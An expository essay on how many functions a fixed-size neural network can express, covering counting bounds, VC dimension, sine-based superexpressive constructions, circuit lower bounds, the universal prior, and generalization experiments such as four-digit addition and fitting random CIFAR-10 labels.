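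Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The function a network computes therefore depends on its implementation as well as its parameters. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) studies networks under this kind of variation. For the count, we can treat the order of operations as part of the architecture, or add a few bits to the description to specify it. We can treat the program that runs the network the same way, since a megabyte of code adds eight million bits, which is negligible next to 1.6 × 10^13. The same limit applies to any software that fits into two terabytes, including its data.

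The bound leaves open whether the network can express every function of 43 inputs, or even of 10. For example, a single threshold neuron with four inputs has five parameters, which take 80 bits at 16 bits each. A truth table for four inputs has only 16 entries, so the bound would allow all 65,536 functions, but the neuron can compute only 1,882 of them.

Much of the difference comes from settings that produce the same function. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 10,000 different neurons has about 2^118,458 orderings, so at least that many settings produce the same function. This accounts for only about 118,000 bits of the difference per layer. Other kinds of duplication can account for far more, and nobody has an exact count for a large modern network.

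### Getting most inputs right

The same count shows that the network cannot agree with every function on even 99% of inputs, once the functions have a few more input bits. If it could, the limit on matching functions exactly would hardly matter in practice.

Let g be a function that the network can express, and let f be a function chosen by tossing a fair coin for each entry of its truth table. On each input, f agrees with g with probability 1/2, independently of the other inputs, so the fraction of the 2^n inputs on which they agree is likely to be very close to 1/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent random quantities, shows that the probability of this fraction reaching 1/2 + ε is at most exp(−2ε² × 2^n).

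Now suppose the network can express M functions. The probability that at least one of them agrees with f on a share of 1/2 + ε is at most M times as large:

M × exp(−2ε² × 2^n).

Because every truth table was equally likely, the same bound applies to the fraction of all functions that the network can match that well.

For the network with 10^12 parameters, M is at most 2^(1.6 × 10^13), or about exp(1.11 × 10^13). Getting 51% of inputs right corresponds to ε = 0.01, so 2ε² is 0.0002. With 56 input bits, 0.0002 × 2^56 is about 1.44 × 10^13. The fraction of functions that the network can match on 51% of inputs is therefore at most M × exp(−1.44 × 10^13), which is at most about 2^(−4.8 × 10^12). With 55 input bits, the bound exceeds 1 and so gives no information.

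Other levels of agreement give:

| Share of inputs to match | Out of reach for almost all functions from |
|---|---|
| 100% | 44 inputs |
| 90% | 45 inputs |
| 75% | 47 inputs |
| 60% | 49 inputs |
| 51% | 56 inputs |
| 50.1% | 63 inputs |

For any function, either "always 0" or "always 1" is right on at least half of the inputs. For almost every function of 63 bits, which is less than eight characters of plain text, the best this network can do is barely better than a constant answer.

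Baldi and Vershynin mention another way to bound the errors, using the length of a function's description. One can describe a function by giving the network that comes closest to it and listing the inputs that network gets wrong. For 56-bit inputs, each item on the list takes 56 bits. Most functions have no description much shorter than their truth table, so for them the list must cover at least about 1.8% of the inputs. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much stronger bound, showing errors on more than 49% of the inputs.

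The shares in the table weight every input equally. A network can still match arbitrary outputs on a much smaller set of inputs, such as a training set.

### Weights with unlimited precision

The 2^(bP) bound does not apply to idealized networks with real-valued weights, which many theoretical results assume. The capacity formula covers such networks when they are built from threshold neurons. Modern networks mostly use smoother operations such as the ReLU, for which the usual tool is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis.

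A network shatters a set of inputs if changing its parameters can produce every possible combination of output bits on them. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. A threshold neuron with two input bits can produce all eight combinations on 00, 01 and 10, but not all 16 on the full set of four inputs, because it cannot compute XOR, so its VC dimension is 3.

Sauer's lemma turns the VC dimension into a count. If the VC dimension is d, then the network can produce at most

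C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

different combinations of outputs on any m inputs. For the two-input neuron this gives 1 + 4 + 6 + 4 = 15, one more than the true 14. Setting m to 2^n gives all Boolean functions of n inputs, and the sum is then at most 2^(dn) if d is at least 3. So a network with VC dimension d has a capacity of at most d × n bits, and unless d is exponentially large, this is tiny compared to 2^n.

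Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, showed that a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers has a VC dimension of at most a constant times W × L × log W, and that some networks come close to this bound. The upper bound holds for a reason similar to the one for a single neuron. Each input cuts the space of parameters into regions, but the cuts are curved because weights from different layers multiply each other. The cuts follow polynomials whose degree is limited by the number of layers, so they can only divide the space into a limited number of regions.

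Bartlett and colleagues also bound the number of functions directly. For a ReLU network and a large enough number m of inputs, the number of output combinations is at most (4emL)^(LW), where e is about 2.718. With m = 2^n, the capacity is therefore at most

L × W × (n + log(4eL)).

For 10^12 parameters in 100 layers, this is about 10^14 × (n + 10.1) bits. With n = 53 inputs, that is 6.3 × 10^15 bits, while the truth table has 9.0 × 10^15 entries. So even with infinitely precise weights, such a network cannot express every function of 53 or more inputs. With 16-bit weights, this limit starts at 44 inputs.

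A real-valued weight can hold a lot of information, but it is hard for an ordinary network to extract. To build networks with a large VC dimension, Bartlett and colleagues store a string of answers in the binary digits of a single weight, which later layers read a few digits at a time. Each further batch of digits needs more layers. They prove that ReLU networks can't avoid this, since a network with L layers and W weights can tell odd numbers from even ones for all numbers below 2^m only if m is at most proportional to L × log(W/L).

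For networks with a single hidden layer, one can also show directly that very precise weights are unnecessary. In *Limits on representing Boolean functions by linear combinations of simple functions*, Williams (2018) considers networks whose output is a weighted sum of s threshold neurons. If the output is always 0 or 1, one can replace the output weights with fractions whose numerators and denominators are at most s^(s/2) without changing the function. For 100 neurons, each numerator and denominator needs at most about 332 bits. Williams cites a similar result by Wolfgang Maass for ReLUs, in which the number of bits needed grows only polynomially with the size of the network and the number of inputs.

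### The sine exception

These limits disappear if a network can use a sine function and infinitely precise weights. Because a sine oscillates forever, the network can use it to extract a digit arbitrarily far along a number.

The following small network can compute any Boolean function of four inputs. It converts the four bits to a number k from 0 to 15, using weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. An exponential unit turns k into 2^k. The network multiplies this by 2π and by an adjustable weight t, takes the sine, and outputs 1 if the result is negative.

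Multiplying t by 2^k moves its binary digits k places to the left. The whole-number part doesn't affect the sine, so the sine is positive if the first digit after the binary point is 0 and negative if it is 1. To compute a function, we write its truth table into the digits of t, with an extra 1 at the end so that the sine is never zero.

For the prime-number function, whose truth table is 0011010100010100, this makes t about 0.2073441. On input 5, the network computes 32 × t, which is 6.635. The sine of 2π × 6.635 is about −0.75, so the output is 1. On input 4, it computes 16 × t, which is 3.3175, and the sine is about 0.91, so the output is 0. Changing t alone gives all 65,536 functions.

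The same design, with one exponential unit and one sine unit, works for any number of inputs. Only the length of t grows quickly, because t needs 2^n + 1 binary digits for n inputs. For 44 inputs, that single weight has about 17.6 trillion digits, more than all the parameters of the trillion-parameter network combined.

Yarotsky (2021), in *Elementary superexpressive activations*, proved a more general result about continuous functions. An activation is a neuron's fixed operation, such as the ReLU. Yarotsky calls a set of activations superexpressive if a network of fixed size can use them to approximate any continuous function to any accuracy by changing only its weights. Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus had shown in 1999 that such activations exist, but their example was a very complicated function built for the purpose. Yarotsky showed that sine and arcsine together are enough.

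The proof divides the range of inputs into small cells, numbered 1 to N, so that the target function is nearly constant on each. One weight, w, is chosen so that none of the numbers sin(w), sin(2w), …, sin(Nw) is a sum of fractional multiples of the others. As a second weight, s, increases, the products of s with these numbers move through their cycles at unrelated speeds, like the hands of N mismatched clocks. Some value of s therefore brings them arbitrarily close to any given combination of positions, including the one that encodes the target function. That value can be enormous, and Yarotsky notes that searching for it is infeasible in practice even for fairly small N.

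Yarotsky also proved that the ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations are not superexpressive, even in combination. The output of a fixed-size network built from them can change sign only up to a maximum number of times, and some continuous functions change sign more often. A sine also oscillates only a limited number of times on a bounded interval, so it is an exception only if its inputs can grow without limit.

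*Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) constructs fixed-size networks that match a function's derivatives as well as its values. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks*, worked out how large the weights have to be in one construction. This construction uses rounding and division instead of a sine, and stores the function's values as the remainders of one huge whole number. For example, the number 100 leaves remainders of 1, 0 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7, so it can store the list 1, 0, 2.

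Fan and colleagues' formula gives an upper bound on the number of bits in a single weight. Suppose a function of one variable between 0 and 1 has values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1. To approximate it to within 0.1, the construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 20 cells and rounds the function's values to 40 levels. Listing those values would take about 106 bits, but the formula allows for a weight of up to about 1,390 bits. For functions of D variables and an error of ε, the bound grows like (1/ε)^(2D) × log(1/ε).

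On an actual computer, the limit applies to all of these constructions. If every parameter has 16 bits, a network with P parameters has 2^(16P) possible settings, whether it uses ReLUs, sines or any other activation function.

### The universal approximation theorem

The universal approximation theorem, the best-known theorem about what neural networks can do, may seem to contradict these limits. It holds that neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes, even with a single hidden layer. People often shorten this to "neural networks can compute anything."

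The universal approximation theorem lets the size of the network depend on the function and the desired accuracy, so for each function some network is large enough. This is consistent with Shannon's counting argument, which fixes the size first and shows that networks of that size cannot express every function.

Baldi and Vershynin point out that a hidden layer of 2^n threshold neurons is enough for any Boolean function of n inputs. This construction again uses one check for each combination of input values, with neurons in place of gates. For 20 inputs it takes about a million hidden neurons and 22 million weights, which is small by current standards. For 44 inputs it takes 17.6 trillion neurons and almost 800 trillion weights.

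The original theorems do not specify how large the network has to be, as the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, proved that the size can be exponential in the number of inputs even for quite simple functions. Their example depends almost entirely on the input's distance from a central point. A network with two hidden layers of moderate width can compute it, but a network with one hidden layer cannot get closer than a certain fixed error unless its width grows exponentially.

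Universal approximation is still possible with rounding, as long as the network can grow. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* proves a version of the theorem for networks that use floating-point arithmetic. However, according to *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, networks with certain activations, such as a correctly rounded cosine, cannot express some functions.

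Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, show how to turn essentially any circuit into a ReLU network by replacing each gate with a small network that computes the same thing. On a digital computer, the resulting network matches the circuit exactly. They conclude that neural networks can perform any reasoning task, which is correct if the network can be as large as the task requires. The number of neurons grows with the number of gates, and almost every function of n inputs needs about 2^n/n gates, so for almost every function this method produces a network whose size is exponential in n.

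## Which functions a size limit leaves out

Nearly all the functions that a size limit excludes are ones that nobody could ever write down or ask for. Most functions that people compute have small circuits, but there are exceptions, including one that can be described in a single sentence.

### Most functions have no short description

Suppose 100 billion people had each described a million different Boolean functions. That would make 10^17 functions, or about half a percent of the functions of six inputs. There are 3.4 × 10^38 functions of seven inputs, and the described ones would be a negligible share of them.

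The program length of a function, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program for one language also runs in another if we put an interpreter in front of it.

Programs are strings of bits, so there is one program of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on. Altogether, 2^k − 1 programs are shorter than k bits. Each computes at most one function, so programs shorter than k bits compute fewer than 2^k functions.

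A truth table for 20 inputs has 1,048,576 bits. Fewer than 2^1,048,476 functions have a program shorter than 1,048,476 bits, so less than one function in 2^100 has a program more than 100 bits shorter than its table. Every function has a program only slightly longer than its table, because a program can store the table and look up the answer. For nearly every function, no formula, English definition or other notation is much shorter than the table, which takes up 2.2 terabytes at 44 inputs.

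Shannon's theorem follows from this count. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (Tonon, 2025) treats a circuit as a description of a truth table, as do Frandsen and Miltersen, who translate circuits into stack programs. For 16 inputs and 3,400 gates, Frandsen and Miltersen's formula gives a program of about 63,700 bits. If we allow another 1,000 bits for an interpreter, any function with such a circuit has a program at least 800 bits shorter than its 65,536-bit table. Almost no function has a program that short, so almost every function of 16 inputs needs more than 3,400 gates.

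### Fast programs become small circuits

A program that runs for T steps has an equivalent circuit of roughly T log T gates, so a quick program never needs a huge circuit.

This can be shown with a simple computer that has a strip of memory cells and a head that reads and writes one cell per step. A grid can record its run, with each row showing the strip's contents and the head's position after one step. Each cell depends only on the same cell and its two neighbors in the row above, so a small circuit of fixed size can compute it. In T steps the head can move at most T cells from its start, so the grid has about 2T² cells, and the full circuit's size is proportional to T².

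Most of that circuit only copies cells that did not change. We cannot leave those cells out, because the head's position depends on the data. In 1979 Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer found a way to rearrange such programs so that the head follows the same path for every input of a given length. The rearranged program takes about log T times as many steps, but its circuit needs gates only along that path.

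A program that runs for a billion steps therefore gives a circuit of about 3 × 10^10 gates, times a constant that depends on the machine. A typical function of 100 inputs needs about 10^28 gates, and a typical function of 1,000 inputs about 10^298.

The circuit also translates into a neural network by the method of Kratsios and colleagues, which replaces each gate with a small network. If each replacement is a suitably adjusted copy of the nine-parameter XOR network, the billion-step program takes about 2.7 × 10^11 parameters, fewer than the trillion in the previous section's examples. But the network also needs enough layers, because some gates may have to run one after another in a long chain.

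### Why useful functions can be cheap

The simulation result alone does not explain why a network of feasible size can tell cats from dogs in a picture, because no one starts with a fast program for that task. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) look for the explanation in physics.

Lin and colleagues give the example of a grayscale picture with a million pixels, each with one of 256 brightness values. There are 256^1,000,000 such pictures, and an arbitrary rule would assign a separate cat probability to each one. Even a typical Boolean function takes more bits to describe than there are atoms in the universe if it has more than 260 input variables. Networks with only thousands or millions of parameters nonetheless do well on such classification tasks. Lin and colleagues conclude that the functions people care about must be a tiny and unusual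 subset of all possible functions, and that the laws of physics explain why this subset resembles the one that networks can compute with few parameters.

Lin and colleagues start their argument with how the data arise. Among pictures of cats, some are more likely than others. The negative logarithm of a picture's probability, given that it shows a cat, measures how surprising the picture is, and physicists call this quantity a Hamiltonian. They say the Hamiltonians that come up in physics and machine learning tend to be polynomials with few terms, low powers and a lot of symmetry.

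We can see how much each of these properties saves by counting coefficients:

| Polynomial in a million brightness values | Coefficients to specify |
|---|---|
| No power above 2 | about 500 billion |
| Also, only adjacent pixels multiply each other | about 4 million |
| Also, the same coefficients everywhere in the picture | 5 |

The five remaining numbers are a constant and four coefficients, one each for a pixel's brightness, the square of its brightness, its horizontal neighbors, and its vertical neighbors. A realistic model of cat pictures would be much more complicated, but the same three properties would shrink it too.

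A network of manageable size can compute such a polynomial because four neurons can approximately multiply two numbers. Let σ be a smooth activation that curves at 0. For small w, the sum σ(w) + σ(−w) is close to a constant plus a multiple of w². Subtracting the sum at w = u − v from the sum at w = u + v leaves approximately a multiple of (u + v)² − (u − v)², which is 4uv. Scaling the inputs down and the output back up makes the result as accurate as desired. The polynomial with five distinct coefficients has about 3 million products, so it takes about 12 million neurons, most of which share the same few weights. Bayes' theorem then turns the polynomials for "cat" and "dog" into the probability that a given picture shows a cat.

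Depth can also greatly reduce the number of neurons a function needs. Lin and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer needs at least 2^n neurons to multiply n variables, which is about a million neurons for 20 variables. A deeper network can multiply the variables in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, until one product remains. For 20 variables this takes 19 multiplications at about four neurons each, or around 76 neurons spread over several layers.

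Later work, notably by Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT, generalizes this under the name compositional sparsity. A function is compositionally sparse if one can build it from a moderate number of simpler functions, each with only a few inputs. This explains how a deep network can avoid exponential size. But every small circuit is also built this way, from gates with two inputs each, so calling useful functions compositionally sparse comes close to saying that they have small circuits, and does little to explain why they do.

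The physical argument also has a gap, because data can be easy to produce but very hard to classify. Suppose someone encrypts each picture with a new random 128-bit key and throws the key away. The encrypted pictures are easy to produce, but the probability of an encrypted picture, given that the original showed a cat, is a sum over 2^128 possible keys. With a good cipher, nobody knows a feasible way to tell the cats from the dogs. So simple physical laws are not enough unless the hidden causes of the data also leave traces that are easy to detect, as they do in ordinary photographs.

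*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that the more interesting question is how networks find the functions that work, going from pixels to dog-sized objects.

### The first hard function

Take all truth tables for 16 inputs in dictionary order, beginning with the one that contains only 0s. The first one that no circuit of 1,024 gates computes is a perfectly definite function. Shannon's count guarantees that it exists. Yet it has a very short program:

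1. Go through the truth tables in dictionary order.
2. For each table, try every circuit with up to 1,024 gates on all 65,536 inputs.
3. Stop at the first table that no circuit matches, and look up the answer in it.

In a suitable programming language this takes perhaps two thousand bits. For larger n and s, only the two numbers in the program get longer.

With three inputs and a limit of two gates, one can do the search by hand. The first 22 tables, from 00000000 to 00010101, all have circuits of at most two gates. The next is 00010110, which outputs 1 when exactly two inputs are 1. If two gates were enough, one would combine two of the inputs, say x and y, into a single bit, and the other would combine that bit with z. But the output must be 0 if x and y are both 0, the same as z if just one of them is 1, and the opposite of z if both are 1. A single bit cannot distinguish three cases,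 so the function needs more than two gates.

The hand search took only 23 tables. We don't know how long it would take for 16 inputs and 1,024 gates, but the count limits how far it would have to go. Fewer than 2^25,600 functions have such circuits, so at least one of the first 2^25,600 tables has no such circuit. All of those tables begin with 39,936 zeros. The first hard function therefore outputs 0 on at least 60% of its input combinations, and whatever makes it hard is in the remaining 25,600 entries of its table.

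The same construction works for the neural network with a trillion 16-bit parameters. The first function of 50 inputs that this network cannot express outputs 0 on at least 98.6% of inputs, so a network that always outputs 0 would nearly match it. The first function of 56 inputs that the network cannot match on even 51% of inputs is harder to approximate but just as brief to define. The calculation with Hoeffding's inequality shows that such a function exists, and a short program could find it by trying all parameter settings, given an absurd amount of time.

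A function with a small circuit also has a fairly short description, but the reverse fails because a short program can run for a very long time. The program that finds the first hard function is short, but it searches through an astronomical number of circuits, so turning it into a circuit with the method above would give a similarly large one.

Williams (2018), in *The Hardest Functions and How to Find Them*, uses a similar search to find the functions of n inputs that require the largest circuits. The search reuses the same space for every table and circuit, so it needs memory proportional to only 2^n, or a few dozen kilobytes for 16 inputs.

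Williams also gives a much faster method for a machine that can instantly find out whether a given table, or any table before it in dictionary order, needs at least k gates. Asking this about the last table, which is all 1s, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the maximum circuit size. Starting from that table, the machine then changes each entry to 0, from left to right, and keeps the change if the new table or one before it still needs the maximum number of gates. The final table is the first of the hardest functions in dictionary order. This takes a number of questions proportional to 2^n, instead of a search through 2^(2^n) tables.

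If P equaled NP, an ordinary algorithm could answer each question in time polynomial in the length of the table. An algorithm could then compute a hardest function for every n in 2^(O(n)) time. Williams concludes that if every function computable in 2^(O(n)) time has a circuit at least one gate smaller than the maximum, then P does not equal NP.

Some more familiar functions may also have short programs but need huge circuits. The rules of chess are short, so a short program can work out who wins with perfect play by searching through the positions. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that any program that does this for a version of chess on boards of any size takes exponential time. It seems likely that the circuits must also be exponentially large, but nobody has proved it.

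### How little anyone can prove about particular functions

The first hard function is explicit in that we can define it exactly. Tonon also presents what the paper calls an explicit family of functions that need exponentially large circuits. Complexity theorists usually require more of an explicit function, for example that a polynomial-time algorithm computes it or that it is in NP. The known lower bounds for functions that meet this stricter definition are tiny.

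A function that depends on all of its n inputs needs at least n − 1 gates, because each gate combines only two values and the output has to combine all n inputs. Most better bounds use gate elimination. If we fix an input to 0 or 1, the gates it feeds either become constant or depend only on their other input, so we can remove them. If we can always find an input whose removal eliminates at least three gates, the circuit must have had at least about 3n gates.

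Norbert Blum proved a lower bound of 3n gates in 1984, which remained the best known for more than 30 years. Li and Yang (2021), in *3.1n − o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions*, raised it to about 3.1n and pointed out that nobody could rule out that every function in NP has a circuit of 10n gates. Mishra and Santhanam improved the bound again in 2026. Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*, credit them with 3.5n, while Yianni and Allahyar (2026), in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*, cite a November revision that proves 4n minus a term proportional to log n.

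For 1,000 inputs, the best known lower bound for an explicit function is around 4,000 gates, while a typical function needs about 10^298. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula has a solution. Yianni and Allahyar prove a lower bound of about 2.43n for it in one encoding, where the earlier bound was n − 1. A lower bound for 3-SAT that grows faster than every polynomial would prove that P is not equal to NP.

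Researchers have proved stronger lower bounds for restricted circuits. Without XOR and XNOR gates, the best bound that Williams gives is about 5n. For circuits with three alternating layers of OR and AND gates, whose gates can have any number of inputs, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports that OpenAI found an explicit function that needs circuits whose size has an exponent that grows faster than √n. One reason unrestricted circuits are so difficult is the "natural proofs" barrier. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in the 1990s that a wide class of proof methods could give strong bounds for these circuits only by also breaking cryptography that most experts think is secure.

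In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, explains that OpenAI's algorithm reduces the exponent from cn to about n log log n/√(log n), ignoring constants. Many results about hard problems assumed the hypothesis and have lost their support, but Shannon's theorem is unaffected because its proof assumes no conjecture.

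The refutation produced a new lower bound for E^NP, the class of problems that a program can solve in time 2^(O(n)) if it gets instant answers to questions in NP. The new bound is a constant times n√(log n), for infinitely many n. Chukhin and colleagues note that no bound that grows faster than n was known for this class until the new algorithm.

Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, explain how to use a fast new algorithm to prove that some functions need large circuits. Some problems can be solved by guessing a solution and checking it in about 2^n steps, but no such method takes only 2^(n/2). We can write the check as an enormous 3-SAT formula. A solution to the formula is a long list of bits, which we can read as the truth table of a function. If that function had a small circuit, we could guess the circuit instead of the whole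 list and use the algorithm to verify quickly that the solution satisfies the formula. That would take less than 2^(n/2) steps, which is impossible, so the function has no small circuit.

Proofs of near-maximum circuit size exist only for more powerful classes. *Symmetric Exponential Time Requires Near-Maximum Circuit Size* (Chen, Hirahara and Ren, 2024) proves such a result for a class in which two opponents each submit an exponentially long string, one for "yes" and the other for "no", and a judge with exponential time compares them. The correct side must have a string that wins against any string the other side could submit. A central tool in this area is range avoidance, in which one is given a procedure that expands short strings into long ones and must find a long string that it never produces. If the short strings describe circuits and the long ones are truth tables, the task is to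 find a hard function.

Chukhin and colleagues came close to a similar bound for NE, the class of problems whose solutions one can check in exponential time. They proved that either some problem in NE needs circuits of at least 2^n/(2n) gates, or a version of VP ≠ VNP holds. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of "P is not equal to NP" for circuits that add and multiply. Later in November, Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved VP ≠ VNP. The algebraic half of the theorem therefore holds, so the theorem can no longer be used to prove a bound for NE.

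### The universal prior

A size limit excludes functions that need large circuits. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed what is now called the universal prior, which instead weights functions by the length of their programs. (A prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses before any data come in.) A universal computer, which can run any program, reads a series of coin flips as its program and computes some function. The flips spell out a particular program of L bits with probability 2^(−L). A function's prior probability is the sum of these probabilities over all the programs that compute it, so a function with a short program has a much higher prior probability than one without.

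The universal prior still gives some weight to inexpressible functions. One possible program is "use the next 2^n coin flips as the truth table". If that instruction takes 50 bits, it comes up with probability 2^(−50), and the coin flips divide that probability evenly among all 2^(2^n) functions. Once n is large enough, almost all of these functions are inexpressible for any given network, so the total weight of the inexpressible functions is close to 2^(−50) or more, however large n gets.

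Labeled examples quickly reduce the weight of the coin-flip program. Compare it with a definite rule whose program takes 300 bits, and suppose the rule gives the correct label for N different inputs. The rule had to get them all right, while a table of coin flips gets them all right with probability 2^(−N). Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior weight by the corresponding probability:

- rule: 2^(−300) × 1
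- coin flips: 2^(−50) × 2^(−N)

The ratio of coin flips to rule is 2^(250 − N).

| Labels | More probable explanation | By a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | coin flips | 2^250 |
| 200 | coin flips | 2^50 |
| 250 | neither | 1 |
| 260 | rule | 1,024 |
| 1,000 | rule | 2^750 |

Each label halves the weight of the coin flips relative to the rule, so the two have equal weight once the number of labels equals the difference between their program lengths in bits. If noise in the labels makes the rule right only 99% of the time, each correct label multiplies the rule's odds by 1.98 instead of 2.

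With 20 inputs and 1,000 labels, 2^1,047,576 functions still fit all the labels. The coin-flip program gives them a combined weight of 2^(−1,050), while the single rule has a much larger weight of 2^(−300). Counting the functions that fit doesn't reveal this difference, because under the universal prior a function's weight depends on its programs. Researchers dispute whether such a prior describes neural networks, although experiments find that networks have some bias toward simple functions.

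Labels do not always rule out inexpressible functions so efficiently. Let R be a rule on 16-bit inputs with a circuit of 24 gates, and let H be the first function that no circuit of 1,024 gates computes. The function R XOR H agrees with R wherever H is 0, which includes the first 39,936 inputs. It still needs at least 1,000 gates, since otherwise combining its circuit with R's through one more gate would compute H within 1,024 gates. But its program is only about two thousand bits longer than R's, so the universal prior makes it about 2^(−2,000) times as probable as R. Labels from those first 39,936 inputs never change this ratio, but a single label from an input where H is 1 would rule out one of the two functions.

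## Whether the limit rules out unwanted generalizations

Training examples fix a network's outputs on only a few of its possible inputs. The network could in principle do anything on the rest, yet trained networks usually generalize, meaning they also do well on new inputs. One possible explanation is that a network of limited size cannot express the functions that fit the training examples but do badly on new inputs.

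### Two examples with one neuron

The majority function of three bits outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1. Suppose we train a threshold neuron on six of the eight inputs and hold out 000 and 111. There are four ways to fill in the two missing outputs, but the neuron can express only the intended one.

The neuron has weights a, b and c and bias d. Input 001 gives 0 and input 011 gives 1, so c + d is negative and b + c + d is at least 0. Therefore b is positive, and similar comparisons show that a and c are positive too. The total for 000 is d, which is lower than c + d, so the output is 0. The total for 111 is a + b + c + d, which is higher than b + c + d, so the output is 1. Any neuron that fits the six examples gets the other two right, regardless of how we trained it.

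Now suppose we train a threshold neuron on XOR and hold out the input 11. Both XOR and OR fit the remaining three examples. A threshold neuron cannot compute XOR, so any neuron that fits the examples computes OR. If we wanted XOR, the limit guarantees that the neuron gets 11 wrong, and we can't tell from the training results because it gets all three examples right.

### Four-digit addition

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) use addition to parody the goal-counting argument. Their example comes from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, in which Caballero and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to add two four-digit numbers, using 992 training problems in some runs.

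There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10^8 addition problems, and the sums range from 0 to 19,998. If a mapping can assign any of these 19,999 sums to each problem, there are 19,999^(10^8) mappings, or about 10^430,100,828. Specifying one of them takes about 14.3 bits per problem, or 179 megabytes in total.

About 10^430,096,561 of these mappings get all 992 training problems right. Belrose and Pope could not compute what share of them also get more than half of the other problems right, because the number was too small for standard high-precision software, but we can bound it by hand. There are fewer than 2^(10^8) ways to choose which half of the problems a mapping gets right, and for each choice, about one mapping in 19,999^(5 × 10^7) gets that half right. The share is therefore less than one in 10^184,900,000. If training picked a mapping at random from those that fit, the network would essentially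 never learn to add.

Belrose and Pope point out that the trained networks do generalize. (For the runs with 992 problems, Caballero and colleagues report a measure of error on new problems instead of the share of correct answers.)

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that such a count makes sense only for functions the network can represent, which excludes nearly all of the mappings. Caballero and colleagues used a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, with a single block. The dimensions they list imply about 200,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, these occupy 0.8 megabytes, so the network can express fewer than 10^2,000,000 mappings. That is less than one in 10^428,000,000 of the mappings in Belrose and Pope's count.

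The limit still allows many functions that generalize badly. The answers to the 992 training problems contain about 14,200 bits, and the parameters hold about 450 times as much, so a network of this size could just store the answers. Suppose each of the eight digits enters the network as ten bits, one for each possible value. We can give a ReLU neuron a weight of 1 on the eight bits that encode a particular problem, a weight of 0 on the other bits, and a bias of −7. The neuron then outputs 1 for that problem and 0 for all others. If we build one such neuron for each training problem, multiply its output by the correct answer, and add up the results, the network is right on all 992 problems and outputs 0 for every other problem.

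This lookup table uses 81,345 parameters. It is not a transformer, so we can't conclude that Caballero and colleagues' network could express the same function, but a limit of 200,000 parameters doesn't rule that out.

Greenblatt's restriction also matters because it can change which kind of function is more common. Suppose we add direct connections from the digits to the output, which can do the addition with 80 weights. A budget of 200,000 parameters then allows 2,438 of the neurons that each recognize one problem.

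| Direct connections | Neurons that store training answers | Neurons left over | Functions that fit the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| add the numbers | 0 | 2,438 | about 10^22,800, each right on over 99.99% of problems |
| always give 0 | 992 | 1,446 | about 10^13,800, each wrong on over 99.99% of problems |

The leftover neurons can change the answers to any other problems. Adding takes fewer parameters than storing 992 answers and leaves more neurons free to vary, so the good functions in this design far outnumber the lookup tables. An actual transformer can be wrong in many other ways, so we can't infer from this which kind is more common there.

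Belrose and Pope note that wider networks usually generalize better, and never worse if one adjusts the initial weights and the learning rate to the width. If generalization depended on the size limit, larger networks should generalize worse, since they can express more bad functions.

### Networks that fit random labels

The best-known evidence that real networks can express bad functions comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They then repeated the training with every label replaced by a random class. The results below are for training without regularizers, techniques meant to keep a network from fitting noise.

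| Network | Parameters | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

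Random labels are unrelated to the images, so the best expected accuracy on new images is about 10%. The networks still fit the training set almost perfectly, although training took longer by what Zhang and colleagues call a small constant factor. A larger Inception network fit 95.2% of random labels on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

There are 10^50,000 ways to label the CIFAR-10 training images. Zhang and colleagues tried very few of them, but they chose the labels at random, and the network fit them. If the network could express only a small share of the labelings, it probably would have failed to fit a random one. So it can very likely express most of them.

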